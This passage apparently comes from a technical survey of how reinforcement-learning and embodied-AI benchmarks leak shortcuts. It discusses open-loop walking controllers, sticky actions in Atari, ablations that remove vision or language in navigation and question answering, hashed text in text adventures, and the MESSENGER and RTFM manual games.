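| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three of the five robots with the same budget and beat SAC on one. The PPO results for Hopper and Walker are identical down to the standard error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. SAC was well ahead on the other four robots, so a richer controller that can sense the robot's state does help. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from sensing, because the oscillators are a very small family of blind controllers. Tripling their budget raised four of the five scores by more than half, so a better blind policy probably exists.

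The controller also relies on some feedback. A second component reads each joint's actual position and speed to turn the desired positions into motor forces. Raffin and colleagues treat this component as part of the robot because real robots usually accept position commands. The mask therefore hides the body's balance, height and speed but leaves a feedback loop at every joint. An agent that had to compute forces from the clock alone would face a harder problem.

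Whether these results expose a flaw in the tasks depends on whether walking needs more than a simple rhythm. Raffin and colleagues lean towards the view that it does not. Their strongest evidence comes from a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. Oscillators optimised in simulation walked at 0.55 metres per second there and 0.36 on the real robot, which was still the fastest walk anyone had recorded for it. SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, because it sent jerky commands. A memorised Asterix sequence breaks if one action arrives a frame late, whereas the oscillators kept working with real motors and friction, so their success is hard to attribute to a quirk of the simulator.

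The same oscillators did worse when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robot with small random forces, about 50 per episode. This is expected, because an open-loop controller cannot sense that the robot is falling. The standard tasks contain no pushes and no uneven ground. They need no change if the designer only wants to teach steady walking on a flat floor. If the aim is to teach balance, the tasks are flawed, because an agent can earn much of the reward without it. Adding pushes would then be the counterpart of sticky actions.

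In experiments with broken sensors, Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor of trained agents, and SAC's performance dropped sharply. SAC agents trained with the noise learned to ignore that sensor and performed much better, so the sensor was not essential for a good result. Masking it only at test time would have suggested that the task required it.

### Atari protocols in 2025 and 2026

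Sticky actions have become common in Atari research but have not replaced other ways of adding randomness. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) used them on 57 games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combined a repeat probability of 0.25 with up to 30 initial no-ops. *STORI* (2025) adds several types of randomness to games such as Breakout and Boxing, with the deterministic game at one end of the scale. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that up to 30 no-ops remain the default in most implementations. He also points out that popular software libraries disagree on other settings, such as whether losing a life ends the episode, so two papers on the same game may not be testing the same task.

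Some papers still train on the deterministic version. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) trained without sticky actions or random starts, then tested the finished policies with a repeat probability of 0.25 to guard against memorisation. This is a sound check on those policies, but it doesn't stop training from rewarding memorised sequences.

*V-ICAL Bench* (2026) and AtariBench, two recent benchmarks for models that process images and text, turn sticky actions off. Fu and colleagues do this to remove randomness from a comparison of models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, each of which plays ten 30-second runs per game. The risk of a model replaying memorised actions is smaller than it was for the Brute, because the models do not train on the games during the test and the prompt contains only the current run. The risk would grow if someone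 tuned a model or its instructions on the same ten runs. V-ICAL Bench evaluates learning from video, so a model could score well by copying the actions in a video if it showed the same game from the same start.

Fu and colleagues compare the models with random actions, which finish near the bottom, and take this as a sign that the benchmark rewards visual control. Random play is too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. They also observe that models often repeat earlier sequences of actions regardless of what the new frames show. Running the same models with the frames blanked out would measure how much of each score depends on seeing the game.

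## Navigation and question answering without sight or without language

An agent that follows written directions through a house has two inputs, its view of the house and the directions, and researchers can remove either one. Any success without the view must come from the text and from regularities in the routes, while any success without the text must come from the surroundings. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, ran both tests on three collections of tasks in simulated homes, because researchers at the time often removed only one input or compared their agents with random behaviour.

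### One network in four versions

At every time step, the navigation networks in this study received the current image, the text, the agent's own previous action and a list of the actions available at that moment. From the list the agent can tell, for example, that a wall blocks the way forward. Thomason and colleagues trained each network in four versions:

- The full version received everything.
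- The vision version received zeros in place of the text.
- The language version received zeros in place of the image.
- The action version received zeros in place of both, so it had only the previous action and the list.

The four versions have the same architecture and number of parameters and differ only in their inputs. A difference between their scores therefore cannot come from the choice of network, as it could in Tao and colleagues' experiments on partial information.

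Matterport Room-to-Room, the best-known of the three collections, uses scans of real homes. Crowd workers described a route in English for each episode, and the agent succeeds if it stops close enough to the end of that route. The published baseline follows a fixed rule of choosing a random direction, taking up to five steps forward, and turning right when the way is blocked. The table gives success rates in percent, in houses the agents had trained in and in new ones. It covers two training methods, teacher forcing and student forcing.

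| Version | Familiar, teacher | New, teacher | Familiar, student | New, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Vision | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Language | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Action | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Published baseline | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

With teacher forcing, the blind agent scored 22.1% in new houses and the sighted agent 19.6%. A blind agent can partly follow an instruction such as "walk past the bar and turn right", because it can turn right and walk until the list of actions indicates that it should stop. It can also exploit patterns in the routes, since an agent in the training data rarely turns left immediately after turning right, and a network can learn how many steps forward a typical route takes.

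The written route is supposed to contain the turns, so not all of the 22.1% is evidence of a leak. Still, an agent can complete more than a fifth of the routes without looking, which the published baseline of 16.3% did not show. The full version's lower score must come from training, since extra information cannot lower the best achievable score. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the images varied so much between houses that they distracted the agent more than they helped it in a new one.

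### The training method changes part of the verdict

Teacher forcing and student forcing are both forms of imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's choices. Here the expert is a planner that knows the shortest path. Under teacher forcing, the agent always takes the expert's action during training, so it only sees the correct route. Under student forcing, the agent takes an action sampled from its own predictions, and the network is trained to predict the action that follows the shortest path to the goal from the agent's current position. The agent strays from the correct route, sees more of the house and learns how to recover, though it may need more training.

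With student forcing the order reverses. The full version reaches 21.8% in new houses and the best single-input version 13.9%, so the full version now appears to combine sight and language. The action version falls from 17.1% with teacher forcing to 3.2%. A likely reason is that under teacher forcing the previous action is always the expert's, so it predicts the next one well, whereas under student forcing it is the agent's own and often wrong.

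The student-forcing scores don't show that the benchmark is free of exploitable cues. The restricted agents trained this way score below the published baseline, a rule that needs neither sight nor language and that a network with a memory could carry out, so they did not do as well as their inputs allowed. The 22.1% from teacher forcing is still valid, and a designer should therefore train restricted agents both ways and keep the higher score. Some of the student-forcing figures may be slightly too high, because Thomason and colleagues report the best success rate on the validation houses across all stages of training.

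In their second navigation task, how strong a cue the vision version seems to have found depends on the reference score. The agent starts at a random place in a simulated kitchen and must approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave, whichever the text names. In new kitchens, the full version succeeded in 18.1% of episodes, the vision version in 7.5%, and an agent taking 100 random actions in 1.5%. The vision version did much better than the random agent, but only slightly better than the roughly 6% expected of an agent that walked as well as the full version and picked one of the three objects blindly. The same estimate for familiar kitchens is 26%, against 35.6% for the vision version. This gap of about 10 points might mean that one object is the target more often than the others, which would be a cue, or only that the objects stand close together.

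### Two ways to generate questions

The same study contains a cleaner comparison between two generators of questions about a simulated home. An agent must move around the home to find the answers. To test question answering separately from navigation, Thomason and colleagues supplied the visual evidence that a perfect navigator would have collected, then removed either the evidence or the question.

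| Accuracy in new environments | EQA | IQUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Question and evidence | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Evidence only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Published or majority baseline | 19.8% | 41.7% |

Embodied Question Answering (EQA) takes existing house designs and fills templates such as "What color is the [object]?" with an object that occurs once in the house. To remove questions with overly predictable answers, it drops every question with a normalised entropy below 0.5. If answer *i* is correct in a share *p*ᵢ of the houses, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of different answers, the usual way to normalise it, gives 0 when the answer is always the same and 1 when all answers are equally common.

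That threshold is lenient. If a bathtub is grey in half the houses and one of five other colours, equally often, in the rest, the normalised entropy is 0.84. The question passes easily, yet a model that always answers "grey" is right half the time. A question with two possible answers would pass even if one of them were correct in 88% of houses. Thomason and colleagues found this pattern in the data, where grey is the right answer to half the questions about bathtub colour and, in general, a question's most common answer is right about half the time.

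IQUAD (the Interactive Question Answering Dataset) has three types of question: whether an object is present, how many there are (from 0 to 3), and whether one object is in another. Its generator arranges the objects at random and pairs each question with several arrangements, so the answer to "Is there a mug in the room?" is yes in some kitchens and no in others. A model that only guesses among the possible answers to each type of question scores 50% on the two yes/no types and 25% on counting, or 41.7% on average. The question-only model also scored 41.7%. The evidence-only model, which had the locations of all the objects but not the question, scored less than two points higher.

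Randomly arranging the scene while keeping the question the same makes the answer independent of what the restricted model can see, as the control generator does in the four-door task. By contrast, EQA's entropy filter only discards the worst questions and leaves the houses as their designers furnished them. IQUAD's randomisation was not perfect. Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, whose own benchmark appears below, count only 5 of IQUAD's 128 questions for which the two answers are equally likely. Given the question-only score, the remaining imbalances must be small or hard to learn.

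The 29-point gap between the question-only model and the majority baseline in EQA overstates the leak, because the majority baseline gives the same answer to every question, while the question-only model can use the wording to choose between colours and rooms. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) lists how often each answer occurs in the first release of EQA. "Brown" is correct for 1,984 of the 8,985 questions and "bedroom" for 978. A model that answered "brown" to every colour question and "bedroom" to every room question would be right 33% of the time. The remaining 15 points or so of the question-only model's accuracy come from the particular object in the question.

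### Question-only models against agents that walk

Anand and colleagues tested whether agents built for EQA did any better than two simple models that never enter the house. The first looks up the question in the training set and gives its most common answer there. If there is no exact match, it uses the training question that shares the most words. This works because 927 of the 933 test questions also occur in the training set, although the test houses are all new. The second averages numerical representations of the words in the question and feeds the average to a linear classifier.

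The table compares the restricted-input baselines with the published agents, which start 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object. PACMAN pairs a planner, which chooses a direction, with a controller, which decides how far to go. Neural Modular Control (NMC) breaks the search into subgoals.

| Accuracy on EQA | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
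| Look-up of the question | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| Averaged words | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |
| PACMAN | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| NMC | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

Only NMC beat the averaged-words model, and only from 10 steps away, where the agent starts less than a metre from the object on average. From farther away, the agents that could move and see answered less accurately than the averaged-words model. Anand and colleagues also trained a model on the last five images of a perfect route, and it reached about 56%. Sight therefore helped a little, but the agents lost that benefit when they had to navigate themselves. The blind model scored only 9.09% on questions about which object is on or next to another. The training set contains few of these questions, and their answers vary more.

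Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) replied in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* that accuracy should not be the only measure. They also measured how much closer an agent gets to the object. From 50 steps away, NMC got 1.70 metres closer and their own agent 2.36 metres, out of an average of 11. They report −0.44 metres for the blindfolded model, which presumably describes random movement, since a model that stayed still would score zero. Either way, the two scores together show that the blind model answers questions without finding the object.

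This is a good rule for reading a leaderboard, but it doesn't change the generator. Wu and colleagues' agent answered 47.29% of questions correctly from 50 steps away, less than the question-only model. If a designer rewarded an agent only for its answers, staying put and guessing would earn at least as much reward as the best navigation available then. Rewarding progress towards the object would remove that shortcut but could introduce another. In the navigation half of EQA, the agent that Thomason and colleagues trained without the question got as close to the object as the agent that read it. When they started 30 steps away, the first stopped 4.11 metres from the object on average and the second 4.17 metres.

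### Familiar houses and remote starting points

Vision alone can be as strong a shortcut as the question. For *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) recorded 2,050 conversations in which one person searched a scanned house for a room and another, who could see the next few steps of the shortest path, gave advice. An agent then had to move towards the room after reading the conversation so far. The researchers again trained versions without images, without text and without either. The table gives the average progress towards the room in metres, for agents trained on a mixture of the human routes and the planner's.

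| Input | Familiar houses | New houses (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Images and conversation | 5.92 | 2.35 |
| Images only | 5.72 | 1.74 |
| Conversation only | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Random direction, up to five steps | 0.42 | 0.83 |

In familiar houses, the agent without language input did about as well as the full agent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Thomason, Murray and colleagues attribute this to the agent having memorized the houses. In new houses, the full agent did significantly better than every restricted version on the test set, as a designer would want.

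Part of the vision-only score may come from how the generator chooses starting points. For each house and target object, it starts the search at the point farthest from all the rooms that contain the object. Many searches therefore begin in the same few places, such as basements, rooftops and lawns. An agent that recognises a basement can infer that the goal is somewhere else, much as the goal-blind agent in the four-door task could exploit the rule that favoured the farthest door. Even the random walker makes some progress, which is easier when most directions lead closer to the goal. The ablations do not separate this cue from memory of the house, but a control generator with random starting points would separate them.

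### Imitation, reinforcement and what each one tests

All the restricted agents described so far in this section learned from correct examples rather than by reinforcement. The question-only models are ordinary classifiers. The navigation agents in both studies by Thomason and his co-authors imitated shortest paths or human routes, as did the agent of Wu and colleagues. Only agents with full input used reinforcement learning. PACMAN and NMC first imitated an expert and then learned by trial and error, which raised NMC's accuracy from 38.74% to 44.32% at 50 steps and PACMAN's from 39.87% to 40.76%.

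Imitation makes the test more sensitive in one respect, because the agent is given the right action at every step and does not need to find a reward by luck. But imitation also introduces new cues. The planner that produces the demonstrations knows the whole map, and its habits, such as never turning back on itself, can help an imitator that sees nothing. An agent that learns from reward alone has no such habits to copy. A blind imitator's success therefore proves that a blind policy exists for the task, but these experiments do not show whether reinforcement learning would find it.

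The question-answering leak in EQA carries over more easily, because an agent rewarded for correct answers only has to learn which answer usually follows which question. The look-up table did this with a few thousand examples.

### Blind models that no one trained for the task

More recent benchmarks use large language models pretrained on vast amounts of text. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,636 questions that people wrote after watching tours of more than 180 real places. Another language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 by its similarity to the human answer, and the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Without images, GPT-4 scored 33.5 and LLaMA-2 scored 28.3. GPT-4V, which accepts images, scored 49.6 on a subset of 500 questions, and people scored 86.8.

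When the agent explores for itself, the gap between blind GPT-4 and GPT-4V almost closes. Blind GPT-4 scored 35.5 and GPT-4V 41.8, with standard errors of 1.7 and 3.2, so the difference is less than twice its standard error if the two errors are independent. GPT-4 scored 34.4, slightly below the blind model, when given a text description of the objects the agent had found and their positions. The exploration did not depend on the question and produced long records full of irrelevant detail.

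When a non-blind agent declined to answer, Majumdar and colleagues substituted the blind model's answer, so the blind baseline also contributes to the other agents' scores. The GPT-4 agents that worked from text descriptions declined up to 55% of the time, so a good part of their score may come from the blind model. GPT-4V declined at most 12% of the time.

None of these models trained on OpenEQA, so GPT-4's score of 33.5 without images reflects its prior knowledge of homes and some lucky guesses, and it reveals little about patterns specific to the benchmark. For the same reason, a blind score at chance is weaker evidence that a benchmark lacks exploitable cues than it would be if the model had trained on the questions. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long first-person videos, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% when given only the questions and their four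 options, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the questions leak very little. The score supports that conclusion for leaks that a model could exploit through general knowledge or obvious flaws in the wording. If the correct option tended to be slightly longer than the others, a model that had never seen any of the answers might not use that cue, but a small classifier trained on half of the questions probably would.

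A generator can also be designed to keep blind models at chance. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) pairs every question with two Minecraft environments that give different answers, and offers those two answers as the options. A blind model that always gives the same reply to the same question is right in exactly one of the two environments, so it scores 50% regardless of what it knows. GPT-4o scored 50.7% blind and 82.7% with screenshots from a human player who had looked for the answer.

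Shelton and colleagues explain why balancing the answers over the whole dataset is not enough. If every environment contains dogs and none contains cats, a designer who asks equally many questions about each gets as many "yes" answers as "no", but a model can still infer the answer from the question alone. Pairing prevents this for any model that sees only the question, including one trained on the benchmark, but it does not rule out cues in the environment itself. If the colour of the walls correlated with the answer, a blind model would still score 50%, and an agent could still succeed without looking for the object.

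### An agent that answers without arriving

*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) turns the blind baseline into a series of conditions that give the model different evidence. Its generator builds routes through simulated houses, from one room to four or more, and writes multiple-choice questions from the simulator's record of which objects were visible when. The questions are about things a traveller would pass on the way, such as whether it saw a sink before a houseplant. The test set has 200 routes and 800 questions with two to four options each, so uniform guessing scores 33.0%. In all the conditions below, Qwen3-VL-4B answered the same questions without training on them.

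| Condition | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The answer options, without the question | 39.0% |
| Blind | Question, options and the name of the target room | 45.4% |
| Closed loop | Question, options and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| Replay | Question, options and the relevant images from the correct route | 57.4% |
| Stored images | The same images, taken from storage | 58.5% |

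In the closed loop the model had to walk to a target object before answering, and it reached none of the 200 targets. It travelled 1.03 metres on average and was usually stuck after a few moves. This was partly because the test program ended an episode after eight steps without a change of position, even if the agent was looking around. The model still scored 45.5% on the questions, one more correct answer than the blind model. An evaluation that recorded only the answers would not have shown that the agent had barely moved.

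The near tie between the blind model and the closed loop is partly a coincidence, because their differences on particular types of question cancel out over the 800 questions. The closed loop scored 61.8% and the blind model 36.3% on questions about whether an object had come into view and then disappeared, but on questions about which room held an object, the closed loop scored 46.3% and the blind model 65.0%. The images therefore changed the answers without improving overall accuracy.

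The blind condition removes the images but also adds the name of the target room, which the closed-loop model doesn't receive when it answers. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this label may explain part of the 65.0% and propose repeating the test without it. They also found that the label can mislead the blind model, which in some answers treated it as the robot's location and declined to answer questions about any other room.

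Replaying the correct route raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence lies along the route and the agent failed to collect it. But replay also selects the relevant images for each question, so the gain reflects both better navigation and better image selection. They also ran each condition only once.

The selection had a leak of its own. For the question "How many different rooms did the robot enter?", the number of images supplied equals the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases. A rule that answers with the number of images scores 59.5%, against 39.7% for the most common answer. The model with images scored 67.2% or 68.1%, so at most a small part of its success on these questions is clearly due to seeing the rooms. The blind baseline could not have found this cue, because removing the images also removed their number. Garg and colleagues recommend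 either supplying a fixed number of images for every question or running a control that replaces each image with a blank one. A model that still did well on that control would have to be counting the images.

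## Text games with scrambled words and games with hidden manuals

A mask can also leave an input in place and remove only its meaning. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tried this on text adventures such as *Zork I*. In these games, the player reads a scene description, types a command such as "open trap" and earns points for progress. Researchers had adopted them as a test of language understanding because a person who could not understand the words would make almost no progress.

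### One reading agent and two masks

Yao and colleagues started from the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), one of the strongest learning agents for such games at the time. Each turn works as follows:

1. The game supplies a description of the scene, including the player's location and possessions, and a list of the commands that are valid at that moment.
2. One neural network converts the description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second network does the same for each command.
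3. A third network combines the two vectors into an estimate of the future score if the agent gives that command now.
4. The agent picks a command at random, with higher probabilities for commands with higher estimates.

Training then moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next turn.

In the location-only version, the agent saw only the name of the room, such as "Living Room", but could still read the commands. In the hashed version, it saw no words. Yao and colleagues ran each text through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same whole number, and used that number to pick a fixed random vector. Two descriptions that differ by one word get unrelated vectors, so the agent can recognise a scene or command it has met before but can infer nothing from a new one.

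They trained each version three times on each of 12 games for 100,000 steps. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes and each game's highest possible score.

| Game | Normal text | Location only | Hashed | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
| Deephome | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 300 |
| Detective | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 360 |
| Dragon | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 | 25 |
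| Enchanter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Inhumane | 21.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 90 |
| Library | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 30 |
| Ludicorp | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 150 |
| Omniquest | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 50 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 70 |
| Zork I | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 350 |
| Zork III | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7 |

The hashed agent beat the normal one on five games, tied on six and lost only on *Zork I*. It averaged 25% of the possible score, and the normal agent averaged 21%. Without *Pentari*, both average about 20%, so the safer conclusion is that the two agents are equally good.

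The location-only agent averaged 12%, although it kept the meaning of the commands. In *Detective* its best single episode earned 350 points, more than the normal agent's best of 337, but its final average was only 86.3. Yao and colleagues conclude that it could find good sequences but not repeat them, because it could not tell situations apart. In *Zork I*, for example, the living room has the same name before and after the player moves the rug that hides a trap door. The only sign of the change is that "open trap" appears in the list of commands. The list therefore reveals information that the mask otherwise hides, much as the list of available moves helped the blind agents in Room-to-Room.

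### Why codes were enough

Each agent was trained and scored on the same game, and Yao and colleagues fixed the game's random seed, so the same paragraphs recurred across episodes. An agent could learn which command works best after each paragraph just by recognising the paragraph, without understanding it or the command. Hash codes are enough for this because, except for rare collisions, every text has its own code. Any policy that reads the text therefore has an equivalent that reads the codes and gets the same score, so the best possible hashed agent and the best possible reading agent are equally good at any single game, however much understanding the story seems to require.

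Varying the random seed did not change this. Yao and colleagues ran each game again with a new seed for every episode. The new seeds changed such things as when a thief appears in *Zork I* and occasionally reworded a description, but most of the paragraphs still came from the same story. The normal and hashed agents both averaged about 17%.

As in CoinRun, whether this counts as a leak depends on the intended task. Memorising *Zork I* is legitimate if the aim is only to win it, but if the aim is an agent that understands language, the identity of each paragraph is an exploitable cue. The fault lies in how the generator samples episodes, not in the wording. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend training on many games and testing on others, where most of the text would be new. They also criticise giving the agent a list of valid commands, because choosing from a short list makes memorising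 easier, while composing commands would make the agent rely more on language.

A small transfer experiment supports the first recommendation. The networks that had learned to encode text in *Zork I* were frozen, and only the final network was trained on *Zork III*, for 10,000 steps. The hashed agent scored about 0.3 and the normal agent less. A version also trained to infer the player's command from two successive scenes scored about 1. That is low out of a possible 7, but higher than the 0.4 that agents trained only on *Zork III* reached in ten times as many steps. Understanding the text helped when the agent changed games, which the original evaluation did not require.

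All the agents also stopped at about a quarter of the available points or less, so the experiment shows only that the normal agent got no measurable benefit from meaning in the part of each game it reached. An agent that understood the text better might use it to explore further. In *Zork I*, the best episode in each run averaged 87 points over three runs for the agent with the additional task, compared with 53 for the normal agent.

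### Meaning and codes together

Hashing succeeded partly because a reading network gives too little weight to some differences between texts. A player whose list of possessions includes "lantern" can go down through the trap door safely, but a player without the lantern dies in the dark. The two lists differ by one word, so a network may give them nearly the same vector, while a hash function gives them completely different ones.

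Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*. Their agent reads the text and also receives two hash codes that record what the game's current paragraph leaves out. One identifies the room by its name and its neighbours' names, since several rooms in a maze may share a name. The other covers the latest description of every room the player has visited, which may include where the lantern is. On six games, the agent averaged 36% of the possible score, compared with 28% for DRRN, which Gu and colleagues report as a 29% improvement.

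That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the codes. The new agent also had an attention mechanism and the additional training task from the earlier study, and DRRN with that task already averaged 30%. The purely hashed agent averaged 34% on the same six games, only two points less than the combination. Gu and colleagues chose these games because more complex agents had done well on them, so the improvement may not carry over to the other six.

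Their stronger evidence that meaning matters comes from removing the networks that read text and leaving only the codes. The average score fell to 21%, or 58% of the full agent's score. In *Zork I* the score fell from 51.2 to 4.13, but in *Detective* it hardly changed, from 288.8 to 281.3. Replacing the codes with the game's own record of its exact state gave almost the same result.

One agent without language averaged 34% and another 21%. Gu and colleagues explain that the earlier, higher-scoring agent had separate codes for the scene, the possessions and the room, so what it learned with certain possessions partly carried over to other rooms. The other agent had a single code for the whole state. That code changes completely when someone opens a window, and the agent has to learn everything again, like the Brute with its separate histories. For a designer, this means that the grouping of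 the scrambled input can decide the result. A researcher who had tried only the single code might have concluded that these games cannot be played well without understanding the words.

### A generator built to require reading

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) presents MESSENGER, a family of games on a 10 by 10 grid designed to prevent such memorising. The agent must fetch a message from one character, deliver it to another and avoid an enemy. Any of twelve characters, including a dog, a plane and a mage, may play any role. They appear on the grid as symbols without names, and an English manual describes which character plays which role, in sentences written by crowd workers.

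Two games can therefore look identical but have opposite solutions. For example, both can have a dog that stands still, a bird that approaches and a fish that swims away. In one game the dog holds the message and the bird is the enemy, and in the other these roles are swapped. Only the manual and the reward differ. An agent without the manual cannot tell which game it is playing until it touches a character, and touching the wrong one ends the game with a reward of −1.

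The chance level follows from the rules. In stage 1, the easiest of three, the characters don't move and one correct contact wins, so an agent without the manual should win a third of the games if all role assignments are equally common. In stage 2, it has to find the message among three characters and then the goal among the remaining two, so it should win one game in six, or about 17%, provided that it can reach the characters it chooses. Random actions won only 7.8% of games in stage 1 and 2.1% in stage 2, so they are again a poor reference.

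Hanjie and colleagues added two controls. The first is in how they split the games between training and evaluation. If the dog is the goal in any evaluation game, it is never the goal in a training game, and the same holds for the message. An agent that has memorised what each character usually does will be wrong about the message and the goal in every evaluation game. Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) call this split adversarial in *SILG*, a benchmark that includes MESSENGER. Their general-purpose baseline did reasonably well on the other four environments but overfitted on MESSENGER.

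The second control concerns how an agent learns which word belongs to which symbol. In what Hanjie and colleagues call multi-combination games, the six "human" characters, such as the plane, the ship and the thief, appear in combinations that vary from game to game. The plane symbol appears with the ship in one game and with the thief in another, but always with a word such as "aircraft" in the manual. An agent can therefore match words to symbols by counting which occur together, without playing at all. In single-combination games, the dog, the bird and the fish only ever appear together. The word "dog" then occurs equally often with all three symbols, so counting does not help. The agent has to touch a character, notice that it has received the message, and infer from the manual that this character must be the dog.

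To measure the effect, they built an agent that matches words to symbols by counting alone. It won 85% of the multi-combination training games in stage 2 but only 22% of the single-combination ones. Their own agent, EMMA, won 96% and 95%, respectively. For each symbol on the grid, EMMA learns to find the relevant sentence of the manual and replaces the symbol with that sentence's content, so the rest of the network can learn a general rule such as "approach whoever has the message".

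### What the baseline without language had

Hanjie and colleagues also report a baseline called G-ID, which has no understanding of language. The table compares its win rates, in percent, with those of EMMA, txt2π and O-Map. The txt2π network reads the manual as a single string, and O-Map is told which sentence describes which symbol. In stage 3, some characters appear on the grid twice, in different roles, and only their movements distinguish the two copies.

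| Agent | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, test | Stage 3, training | Stage 3, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-ID | 89 | 18 | 3.6 | 5.2 | – | – |
| txt2π | 98 | 2.5 | 94 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| EMMA | 88 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 22 | 10 |
| O-Map | 97 | 97 | 96 | 87 | 85 | 80 |

G-ID's poor results don't prove that winning requires reading the manual. G-ID doesn't get the manual, but it gets a list of which symbol has which role, which is all the information it needs to win. It fails because its network doesn't learn to use the list for new combinations, and in stage 2 it never learns the training games either. Every baseline gets some information about the roles. A proper test would train EMMA with a blank manual and compare its score with 33% in stage 1 and 17% in stage 2.

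The training games would probably fail that test. The six human characters form 20 possible sets of three, and the other two worlds add one set each. If every set occurs in the 44 training games, each appears with an average of two of its six possible role assignments. An agent without the manual that had memorised these games could win half of them in stage 2, three times the chance level. The first control creates this cue because it keeps some roles for the evaluation games and so leaves them out of training. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* that the separate role assignments lead agents to learn false links between characters and roles.

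The results of txt2π fit this explanation. It won 94% of the training games in stage 2, too many for an agent that ignored the manual, unless the movements also revealed the roles. It won only 0.3% of the test games, far fewer than guessing without the manual should produce. It seems to have used the manual only to tell which of the few familiar assignments applied, and to have kept using those assignments when it met a new one. Hanjie and colleagues also attribute the failure to overfitting to the pairs seen in training. Making the games look identical stops an agent that cannot see the manual from succeeding, but an agent that can see it can still use it as a label for a familiar assignment.

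Deleting a random sentence from the trained EMMA's manual cut its win rate on the stage 2 test games from 85% to 33%. With three characters and three roles, the two remaining sentences are enough to work out the third. The win rate fell because EMMA wasn't trained on short manuals, which is the usual problem with masking inputs only at test time.

Later work has raised the scores without changing the training games. Peng and colleagues penalised their agent for keeping any information about a character's identity in its internal summary of that character's role. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) lists that agent's test win rates as 88%, 76% and 32% for the three stages. Nguyen and Lee's own agent, which learns to predict what will happen in the game and practises on the predictions, reached 100%,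 51.6% and 35.0%. It won 96.6% of stage 2 test games when they kept the movements from training. In all the stage 2 training games, one character chases, one flees and one stands still, so an agent can match sentences to characters by movement alone. This method fails when all three characters chase. Nguyen and Lee suspect that their agent did worse than Peng's in stage 2 because of this regularity and the false links between characters and roles.

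*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes a model trained with no text, although it predicts the game rather than playing it. A standard network with access to the manual was only marginally better than this model. The paper's three test sets also help locate the cue. The easiest set puts familiar characters in new groups but keeps each one's role and movement the same as in training, so a model can still guess these from the character's identity. The two harder sets give every character at least one new attribute, which makes those guesses unreliable.

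### RTFM and the missing ablation

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019), an earlier game with a manual, instead randomly reassigns the monsters' teams and weaknesses in every episode. Each episode has two monsters and two items on a grid. The agent receives a goal, such as defeating a certain team, and a document listing each monster's team and which monsters each type of item works against. To win, the agent must pick up the right item and then attack the right monster.

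The paper does not include an agent trained without the goal or without the document, so the game has no direct test for leaks. Going by the rules, an agent without the document should have a 25% chance of winning, because the team name is useless to it and it has to guess both the item and the monster. An agent without the goal should have a 50% chance, because it can still work out which item defeats which monster and only has to guess which monster to attack. A higher score in either case would suggest an exploitable cue.

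The ablations removed parts of the network but no text. On the simplest version of the game, the full network won 84% of the training games on average, with large differences between runs, and each of the three reduced networks won 49%. That 49% is almost the same as the expected score without the goal, but the reduced agents clearly used the goal, since they often picked up a random item and attacked the correct monster. A simpler network won 24%, about what an agent that couldn't read the document would get. These results show that the networks differ in how well they read, but they don't show that the generator is free of leaks.

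### The same scene with different goals

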